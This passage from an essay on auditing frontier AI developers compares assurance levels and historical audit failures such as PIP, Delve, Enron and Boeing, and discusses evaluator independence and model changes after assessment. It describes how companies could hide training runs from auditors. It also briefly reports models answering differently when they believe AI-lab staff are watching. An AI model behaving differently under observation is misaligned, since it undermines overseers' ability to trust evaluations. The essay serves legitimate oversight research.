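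An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks the company's safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. The audit can expose negligence, selective reporting of good results and rules that staff ignore. The auditor would have a good chance of finding the four failed tests, the deleted files and the unwatched weekend alarms in the coding agent's records. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively lying. The auditor could therefore miss an undisclosed training run, or the planted files if they were in a part of the training data that nobody sampled.

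At AAL-3, the auditor has all the training data and a full account of the company's computing power, and can expect to detect most concealment, including large secret training runs. An oversight body also receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit. Very sophisticated fraud could still go undetected, for example if the company has corrupted the monitoring tools or colluded with others. The auditors have to assume that the tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

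AAL-4 drops most of that trust. Its methods come partly from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat. Auditors should be able to detect even fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a model that lack safeguards. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They concede that completely new methods of evasion could still succeed.

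In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues said in their summary that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was yet technically and organisationally feasible. Later in the paper, they call AAL-3 at least "very difficult" and use "infeasible" only for AAL-4. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They expected AAL-2 to become possible in the first half of 2026.

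The embedded evaluations agreed since then do not fit neatly into one level. METR's team at Anthropic has access that resembles AAL-2 or better in many areas, but it cannot see the models' architecture. Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, which is long enough for AAL-2, but it will examine only four claims about one kind of misbehaviour. A developer could truthfully describe either project as deep, so a single grade for a whole company would need to come with a list of what the auditors examined at that depth.

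### A certified quality system and the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. European law required an outside assessor. PIP used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved the company's quality system and the implants' design file. The approved design specified a medical-grade silicone gel from an outside supplier. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel that it mixed itself from industrial ingredients.

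TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and March 2008, according to facts the Court of Justice of the European Union recounted in a later case. It announced every visit in advance and did not examine PIP's business records or order tests of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the certifier. A French court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

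French regulators uncovered the substitution in March 2010, after the fraud had lasted about nine years. Surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, and inspectors who went to the factory found ingredients that were not part of the approved gel.

PIP could show its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, good procedures for making an implant that it had mostly stopped making. TÜV Rheinland worked with PIP for longer than an AAL-3 audit might last, but its access was closer to AAL-1 because it depended on what PIP chose to show it. An AI developer could similarly show auditors the complete records of one training run while selling a model from another.

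### A certificate three weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Many could not get out because exits were locked and windows had bars. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard for working conditions, including health and safety. RINA based its decision on inspections by a Pakistani subcontractor.

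A Karachi court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire. No auditor could be expected to foresee arson, but fire exits have to work whatever the cause. A factory can also unlock its doors for an inspection and lock them again afterwards, so the locked exits alone do not prove that the inspectors overlooked anything. The barred windows are harder to explain, because a manager can't easily remove the bars before an inspection.

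Output tests would have revealed nothing about the exits at Ali Enterprises, even if the factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, had tested every pair of jeans it bought. Outsiders depend on someone examining the factory or company itself to learn about risks to workers, or about risks that arise inside an AI company before it releases anything. Someone did examine Ali Enterprises, and a buyer who saw the certificate had better reason to feel reassured than one who saw nothing.

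### The allegations against Delve

PIP deceived its certifier. The allegations against Delve, an American start-up, are that evidence and conclusions existed before any auditor had examined anything. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits such as SOC 2. It is not an accounting firm, so it may not issue SOC 2 reports itself.

The accusations became public in March 2026. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, wrote under a pseudonym as an employee of one of Delve's clients, with help from people at others. According to the post, the group began to investigate after an email told several hundred clients that Delve had left their confidential audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet. Its main allegations are:

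- The software came with ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, a list of ten standard risks and three invented security incidents. Clients only had to accept them.
- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, and accounting firms signed them without real checks.
- A public "trust page" listed a client's security measures before the client had done any work. DeepDelver's own employer never carried out some of the measures on its page.

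Corporate Compliance Insights relays the claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the same grammatical errors. Draft reports allegedly contained the auditor's conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence.

Delve denies the central charge. TechInformed reports that on 20 March the company said it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final opinions, and that customers may bring their own auditor. Four days later it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break into a system. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims, selective screenshots and data taken out of context (The Tech, *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026). By then, the start-up accelerator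 Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways".

Delve conceded some shortcomings, though its concessions do not amount to an admission of fraud. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* quotes Delve's chief executive as writing that the company "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard". Delve also said it would drop auditors that did not meet its standards and make clear that its templates for documents such as board minutes were only starting points.

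DeepDelver is anonymous and plainly hostile to Delve, which is a reason for caution. But the group published what it says are the leaked reports, so others can check at least part of its case. Shared wording proves little, since auditors often reuse standard text. Identical test results or risk assessments for companies with different systems would be much harder to defend. DeepDelver also admits that its own employer had no time to rewrite its policies and accepted them even though the employer knew they were inaccurate. If that is typical, some clients had reason to doubt their reports.

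### LiteLLM and the official response

One of Delve's clients was LiteLLM, whose software lets companies send requests to many AI models through one gateway. In March 2026, credential-stealing malware got into the open-source version of the software. LiteLLM had hired Delve twice for security certification. Shortly after the attack, it announced that it would recertify with Vanta, a Delve competitor, and choose its own independent auditor (DigitalToday, relaying TechCrunch). In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia promised to renew both the SOC 2 Type 2 report and the company's certificate to ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

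LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later announced that the recertification was complete and that an independent auditor had validated it. The notice does not name the auditor or mention ISO 27001. A new report covers a new period, so it cannot show whether the earlier reports were sound. The malware does not show that they were unsound, because even a genuine SOC 2 report does not guarantee security, as Jeff Brown points out in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

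As of late November 2026, no court, regulator or professional body is known to have published a finding against Delve or its auditors. The AICPA, which wrote the SOC 2 criteria, has said it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it has not named. It can act against its members if it finds they ignored professional standards, and can refer unlicensed firms to state authorities.

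Accountants were worried about quick SOC 2 reports before the allegations appeared. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy warned them that agreeing to unrealistic deadlines, or taking clients from a platform that promises favourable results, could call their independence into question. *The Delve Scandal*, written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, says the alleged practices are probably not the norm, but that there is no way to tell.

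In May, the AICPA changed its guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other accounting firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewing one SOC 2 file often doesn't reveal the problem. If a reviewer sees warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, the review team may now select about five files from different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work did not meet professional standards.

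Auditing the production process is a sensible response to the kind of fault DeepDelver describes. A customer who reads one copied report sees a tidy document about one company, and only someone who compares several reports can see that the auditor has described different companies in the same way.

### Which checks would have caught each case

Any of the three kinds of check would have detected PIP's fraud fairly easily. A laboratory could have bought implants from hospitals and compared their gel with the approved one. Even if only half the implants contained the wrong gel, five chosen at random would have had a 97% chance of including at least one. An auditor could also have asked the approved supplier how much gel it had sold to PIP and compared that with the number of implants. An unannounced visit would have given staff no time to clear the storeroom. The supplier's sales figures were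 probably the best protection, because PIP could hide drums and papers but had no control over another company's accounts.

At Ali Enterprises, the most useful check would have been a surprise visit during a working shift, with an inspector trying every exit. Private interviews away from the factory could have established whether managers normally kept the doors locked. Building plans would have helped identify missing exits, but would not have shown whether doors were padlocked.

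If the allegations against Delve are true, simple spot checks would have exposed the false evidence. DeepDelver writes that Delve signed off on its company's compliance with the American law on health data even though a few of the company's laptops could not encrypt their disks. An auditor who asked to see a handful of laptops might have noticed, and calling a director to ask about a board meeting would have tested whether the minutes were accurate. But these checks only work if the auditor wants to find problems. To catch an auditor who signs without checking, an outside reviewer has to compare reports from many clients, as the AICPA now recommends.

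For AI developers, the equivalent combination would be to test the model through an ordinary customer account, compare the company's compute records with bills from its cloud and electricity suppliers, and choose logs and staff for examination without notice. Brundage and colleagues list short-notice inspections only at AAL-4, alongside technology that does not yet exist in usable form. There is little reason to delay simpler surprise checks until then, since the engineers who visit power strip factories already normally arrive unannounced. An unannounced visit to a data centre would reveal little about an AI model, because the visitor would see only racks of chips. But an auditor who already works inside the company could pick a checkpoint or a week of safeguard logs in the morning and ask to examine it that afternoon.

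## How choosing and paying the auditor affects the findings

An auditor who can request any model checkpoint at a few hours' notice may still choose not to examine it closely. In most audit markets, the audited company selects and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. If the auditor passes a dangerous product, most of the harm falls on other people.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor makes $500,000 a year from one AI developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. A harsh report that drove the client away would cost the auditor $2.5 million. A false pass would cost the auditor something only if the fault did damage and a court or regulator traced it back to the audit. If the chance of a $10 million penalty is 5%, the expected cost is $500,000. The auditor would then expect to make more money by being lenient if it saw more than a 20% chance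 that an honest report would drive the client away. The public might face a 5% chance of a $1 billion loss, but the auditor would not bear that expected cost of $50 million.

Who chooses and pays an auditor can affect the findings even when the auditor is not corrupt. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in 1997 that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. If so, changing who pays might achieve little. An experiment in India tested whether changing who pays makes a difference.

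### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires a private auditor, whose team visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

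A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But the low prices suggested that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work would have cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800) at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees.

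The researchers took all 473 plants they judged eligible in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions and randomly put 233 of them under a reformed system. The other 240 carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small margin.
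- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated this for each pollutant:

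(auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

The researchers averaged the results for water and for air separately, then averaged the two. A score of zero means the readings matched, and a negative score means the auditor reported less pollution than the college found. For example, one measure of organic waste in water had a legal limit of 30 milligrams per litre and a standard deviation of 203. If an auditor reported 28 and the college measured 130, the score for that pollutant would be (28 − 130) / 203, or about −0.5.

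Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took back-checks at a sample of plants still under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. The approximate results across all pollutants were:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Excess reported by auditors | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

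The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors rarely failed readings that met the limit, they passed roughly 65% of the readings that broke it under the old system and about 14% under the new one. A report of "within the limit" was about 66% likely to be true under the old system and about 92% likely under the new one.

Auditors under the old system often reported readings just inside the limit. Across all pollutants, about 37% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with about 10% of the back-checks. For dust and soot from boilers, the figures were 73% and 19%. A plant that reports a narrow pass attracts less attention than one that reports almost no pollution. The reform did not end this practice. In the reformed group, 39% of audit readings for dust and soot were still in that range, compared with 14% of back-checks.

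Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reformed group. This is strong evidence that the market, rather than a shortage of honest or skilled auditors, caused most of the false reporting.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they thought the extreme readings were genuine.

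The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, but many remained over the legal limit, so the share of readings within it barely rose. These plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator threatened to close a plant, or had its power cut off, in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A more truthful audit of an AI developer would have a similar effect only if somebody acted on bad results.

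### What the experiment cannot separate

The reformed plants got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, higher pay or back-checks. Duflo and colleagues say they had too few plants to test each part separately.

Because the bonus began only in the second year, there is some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, after falling through the first year. The timing was not random, so something else could have changed at the same time, but the jump is consistent with paying for accuracy having helped. There is also tentative evidence that the back-checks helped. Once the colleges began checking plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client checked reported more accurately under that system.

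The parts probably depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money without doing better work. Back-checks alone do little if plants can still choose auditors known for leniency, and random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. This study would therefore only weakly support an AI scheme that copied just the central pool.

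Two years is also a short time, and the checkers might have started colluding with the auditors later. The researchers roughly estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Credit ratings: shopping for a lenient assessor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. Many investors treated the top grade, AAA, as a sign that a security was almost certain to pay. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl describes how a bank that met resistance at one agency would go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government recognition, but the penalties for bad ratings were distant and too small to threaten them. If they had refused business, they would have lost market share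 immediately.

Shopping weakens a mark even if every assessor is honest. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, an assessor passed 95% of safe firms and 20% of unsafe ones, and a marked firm had about an 88% chance of being safe. Suppose that a firm can now try three such assessors in turn, whose mistakes are independent, and mention only a pass. The chance that an unsafe firm gets at least one pass is:

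1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

Almost every safe firm now passes, but so do about 195 of the 400 unsafe ones. The probability that a firm with the mark is safe falls to about 75%, even though no assessor has lowered its standards. Requiring applicants to disclose every assessor they approached would remove much of this problem.

The agencies' standards did slip, however. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang, which found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that sold ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This suggests that the agency knew enough to give better ratings but often didn't. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more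 business at stake.

Conflicts of interest explain only part of the failure. The rating agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once. An agency with the same models but no commercial pressure would still have misrated many securities.

### Enron: selling other services

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company, and also sold it consulting, tax advice and other services. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from the other work. An auditor in this position could lose more than the audit fee if it upsets the client. Its auditors may also have to judge arrangements that their consulting colleagues helped design.

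In early 2001, Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Enron's auditor Andersen, objected to how Enron was accounting for some of its deals. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off Enron matters. By the end of the year, Enron had admitted overstating its profits by more than half a billion dollars and had filed for bankruptcy.

The audit fees alone were large enough to make Andersen reluctant to lose the audit, and consulting fees added to the pressure. Accounting researchers who have compared many companies disagree about whether auditors who also sell other services generally do worse audits. Congress nonetheless restricted the services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It still let companies choose their auditors and did not require them to change firms regularly, although three former heads of the American financial regulator testified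 in favour of such a requirement.

An evaluator that hopes to sell a developer further services has a reason to please the developer, and the fee for the evaluation alone would not reveal it. Among AI evaluators, Accenture and Goodfire are closest to this position. Accenture already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic when it became the company's evaluator, and Goodfire's work inside OpenAI is partly to help OpenAI's own researchers. There is no evidence that either has softened a finding.

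### Boeing: pressure on employed assessors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of Boeing's employees check parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. They know the aircraft far better than a visiting official could, and the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself. But Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

The system came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A US House committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had failed to pass on important safety information. Some had raised concerns inside Boeing without telling the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported what the survey called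 potential undue pressure.

Boeing controlled the careers of the employees who were checking it. This gave them a conflict of interest, although Boeing could not choose another regulator and they had no consulting to sell. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more say over who fills these posts and by penalising managers who interfere with the employees' work.

AI developers' own safety researchers are in a similar position when they help an outside evaluator. They usually know where the embarrassing evidence is, but they work for a company that might prefer to keep it private.

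### Who pays AI evaluators, and who lets them in

METR relies on donations and has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Because METR has no fee to lose, its criticism of a developer is probably easier to publish and more believable.

Donations can also create conflicts of interest. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits. According to Fortune (2026), its funders include charitable funders and the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain customers if audits became common. AVERI also takes donations from current and former employees of leading AI companies, but not from their executives. Brundage says the employees who donate "would love to see more accountability". Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for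 licensed private verifiers, also funds AVERI. It says on its page for Axios' *Bill spotlight* that it takes no corporate donations.

Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer to grant access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A research group that loses access to one of the few leading developers may be unable to do the work its donors fund. A developer can also punish an evaluator for a critical report without complaining about it, by offering a narrower project next time.

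The contracts leave developers considerable room to limit what auditors see. Apollo Research may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. The same limit applies to redactions. All three reasons can be legitimate, but they are often hard for an outsider to challenge without seeing the withheld information.

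In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle is that developers should have time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. It becomes a problem if the developer can keep extending it, or if the final report says only that the model passed after the fix. The programme that followed in November also has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on what OpenAI calls "cool off periods". The term usually means a wait before someone moves between an assessor and the company it assesses.

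Evaluators have proposed common terms so that each one doesn't have to bargain alone. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to use evaluators with full editorial control and to give several groups the same access as the developer's own safety staff. A developer gains less by excluding the most critical group if others have access and can still report the same problem.

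### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

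OpenAI first said that the three researchers had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which people familiar with the matter said that the information had gone to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI maintained that the misconduct went further. In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, it said that a thorough investigation had found a serious breach that the researchers' letter left out. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and declined to discuss the details.

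The researchers call these reasons pretexts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

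Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter, the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, as reported in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. The letter adds that she told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. It also says that the group coordinated with board members and senior executives on its contact with outsiders, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

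The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published its investigation's findings, and may have legal reasons not to. The researchers have described their conversations but cannot prove what was in OpenAI's file. METR, which knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment to NPR.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. They also feared that colleagues would become afraid to talk to evaluators, which is harder to check. That could happen even if their account is wrong and OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. An employee who knows that someone lost his job over the way he spoke to METR, but not what he said, has a reason to say less.

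The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The November contracts partly do this with their lists of approved employees and attestation process. These rules protect employees who follow them, but they also let the company know who is talking to the assessors, which may discourage employees from sharing bad news. A confidential channel to the evaluator, with protection against dismissal for using it, would address that problem more directly.

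### The argument for competing private verifiers

Some people who want stronger oversight of AI still think developers should choose among private assessors. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University proposes that governments license private regulators and hold them to public safety goals, while developers pay for their services. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, supports a similar system that he compares to bank supervision. Fathom has turned it into model legislation, and several American states have considered versions of it.

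*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, summarises the case for private verifiers before criticising it. Supporters argue that legislators and officials know less about AI than the companies building it, and that rules written today may not fit next year's models. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology and have a reason to keep improving their tests because they compete with each other. Under the system described in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government would set the required outcomes, so the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be separate bodies. A verifier that failed to secure those outcomes could lose its licence.

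Fathom also argues that the current alternative is worse. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by one of its staff, says that laws that only require developers to publish their safety plans leave them to evaluate themselves. The article compares independent verification to a crash test, which examines the product itself instead of checking whether the manufacturer kept its promises.

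Scholl replies that verifiers would compete mainly on speed and price. Each would check only what its licence required, because a developer that wanted a quick certificate would leave a stricter verifier for an easier one. Customers might not object. Someone buying a house wants strict fire rules because a fire could kill them, but a company buying an AI service may prefer useful features to precautions that mostly protect strangers. Scholl adds that Fathom's version omits a power that private regulators had in an earlier proposal by Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which let them impose real penalties on a client without dropping it and losing its fees.

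The threat of losing a licence gives auditors some reason not to be lenient, but the government has to notice the leniency first. Credit rating agencies also had official recognition, and their mistakes became obvious only after the securities they had rated failed.

The case for private expertise is convincing, and the Gujarat experiment supports it. The private auditors there could do accurate work, and did much more of it when the plants stopped choosing and paying them. That weakens the case for letting developers pick their own verifiers. A government could license several private bodies for their expertise and still decide which one examines each developer.

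### Assigned auditors, pooled fees and reputation

Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition meant to make verifiers innovate. The bonus in Gujarat shows one way to keep some of that competition, because auditors who could not compete for clients still competed to be accurate. However, the researchers could calculate that bonus because the colleges could measure the same waste water again, and nobody can check an estimate of the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe by measuring it again.

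Smaller findings are easier to repeat. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same checkpoint, or draw a new sample from the same safeguard logs. Evaluators whose results were regularly more favorable than the second team's would earn less or lose future assignments. This would catch invented and careless results, but not problems that both teams miss.

Assigning evaluators at random would also be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 firms were auditing plants in the first year. Few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and their skills differ, so biosecurity specialists would be a poor choice to inspect training code. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems, which is why Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields. A workable scheme might be to choose a team from a short list of qualified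 ones for each subject and keep it for two or three years.

Pooled fees would be simpler to introduce. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. An evaluator could then criticise one contributor without losing its fee, provided that an independent body decided how to spend the money. But a pool would not solve the problem of access if each developer could still choose which evaluators to admit. It would have made little difference to METR, which already refuses payment.

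Reputation gives evaluators some reason to be honest without any new law. Evaluators who sign their names to research have more to lose from a false pass than an anonymous inspector, and Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that even auditors in Gujarat could charge more if they were known for accuracy. Arthur Andersen's clients left it after the Enron scandal, but that was too late to protect Enron's shareholders, and so few large accounting firms remain that governments hesitate to destroy another. According to Scholl, an accounting firm that had worked for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000.

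### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

The essay in AI Frontiers argues that mandatory liability insurance is a better approach. The state would require developers to insure against harm their models cause, and insurers would assess the risk before agreeing to cover it. An auditor who passes a dangerous developer usually keeps the fee, but an insurer that makes the same mistake has to pay claims out of its own capital.

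In the example at the start, a 5% chance of a $1 billion loss gave the auditor an expected penalty of only $500,000. An insurer that had agreed to cover the first $200 million would expect to pay:

0.05 × $200 million = $10 million

That is 20 times as much, so the insurer has a much stronger reason to find the fault, raise the premium or demand safer practices. But it still bears only a fifth of the expected $50 million in harm. The worst accidents would cost far more than any policy would cover, and an insurer that could lose at most $200 million has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $100 billion one.

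Insurers may also be better placed than their customers to pay for precautions that benefit many people. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, so the owner gets only part of the benefit. A company that insures most of the street saves money on all the houses it covers, so it has more reason to encourage the work. An insurer of several AI developers might similarly pay for research into a fault that all their models share.

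Insurers know very little about these risks. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they cannot see which models a customer uses, how the customer manages them or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and the industry still never built a good way to verify its customers' security. Its premiums priced the risk but did little to reduce it. Catastrophes caused by frontier models would be even harder to price, because insurers have almost no past claims to learn from.

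An insurer would therefore probably have to hire the same evaluators that developers use now, and would need the same access to models and staff. But the insurer would choose the evaluators, and would lose money if they were too lenient. The developer would still choose the insurer, so the law would have to set a minimum amount of cover and ensure that insurers could afford to pay claims. Otherwise a developer could buy a cheap policy from an insurer that asked few questions and had little capital to lose.

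## What changes in an AI system after it has been assessed

Developers keep training models after outsiders have tested them, and they can also change the software around a model without changing the model itself. An insurer could therefore hire a strict evaluator in January and be covering a noticeably different system by March. The evaluator's report may still accurately describe the version tested, but customers would be using another one.

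### From training to the customer

Suppose a developer trains a model, M, to predict enormous amounts of text, which produces an initial set of weights. In post-training, the developer turns M into an assistant by showing it good answers and rewarding responses that score well. An outside laboratory tests a checkpoint from late in post-training. If the developer then trains M for another two weeks because staff dislike its tone, nearly every weight may change slightly, and the laboratory will not have tested the resulting model.

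Developers often continue post-training a model after its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new post-training.

The developer may make M cheaper to run by rounding its weights, which is called quantization. For example, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the weights' memory use to about a quarter, but the rounding also changes some answers.

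The developer then writes a system prompt, a set of instructions placed ahead of every conversation. OpenAI used one in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The developer can also loosen the filters, for everyone or for one customer.

A router may send a conversation to a different model. In 2025 OpenAI's router sent conversations that showed acute distress to slower reasoning models, but after an update that October it sent some of them to GPT-5 Instant. Developers also set how long a model reasons before it answers. When OpenAI shortened this time for GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026, it lowered the "Extended" setting by mistake and did not restore it until 4 February.

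New tools can make an existing fault more harmful. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* announced a wallet that lets ChatGPT's agents pay for purchases the user has approved. The announcement names no new model, but an agent that misreads a web page could now cost its user money.

With memory, a model can use what it learned in earlier conversations. Anthropic's *Release notes* record an extension of Claude's memory on 25 August 2026, with memory on by default for free users and some paying ones. A testing laboratory that uses a new account won't see the effects of memory. These could matter, because Krywko reports that Transluce found frontier models answered somewhat more cautiously when they believed the user worked at an AI laboratory, though the difference was small on average.

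Finally, a customer may fine-tune M, which means training a copy of it further on the customer's own data. Anyone can do this if the developer has published the weights.

| Change | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| Post-training | A new name or release note, if the developer issues one |
| Numerical precision | Usually stated for downloadable models; normally nothing for hosted ones |
| System prompt | Whatever the developer chooses to publish |
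| Filters | That something blocked a request, but often not whether it was the filter or the model |
| Routing | In ChatGPT, the name of the active model if the user asks |
| Thinking time | Faster or slower answers, and sometimes a release note |
| Tools and memory | Most new features, because developers advertise them |
| Customer fine-tuning | Known to the customer, but usually not to the people who use the customer's product |

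Outsiders hear most about new features and least about changes to precision, filters and prompts. A developer can also change the text produced by models it has already released. According to Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes*, on 3 November 2026 Anthropic began watermarking the output of three existing Claude models with a hidden pattern that identifies text as machine-written. The watermark probably has little effect on safety, but the developer could make a riskier change to an existing model just as easily.

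### Four ways to be right about a part and wrong about the company

Brundage and colleagues describe four versions of what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor treats a finding about one part of a company as a conclusion about the whole company's risk.

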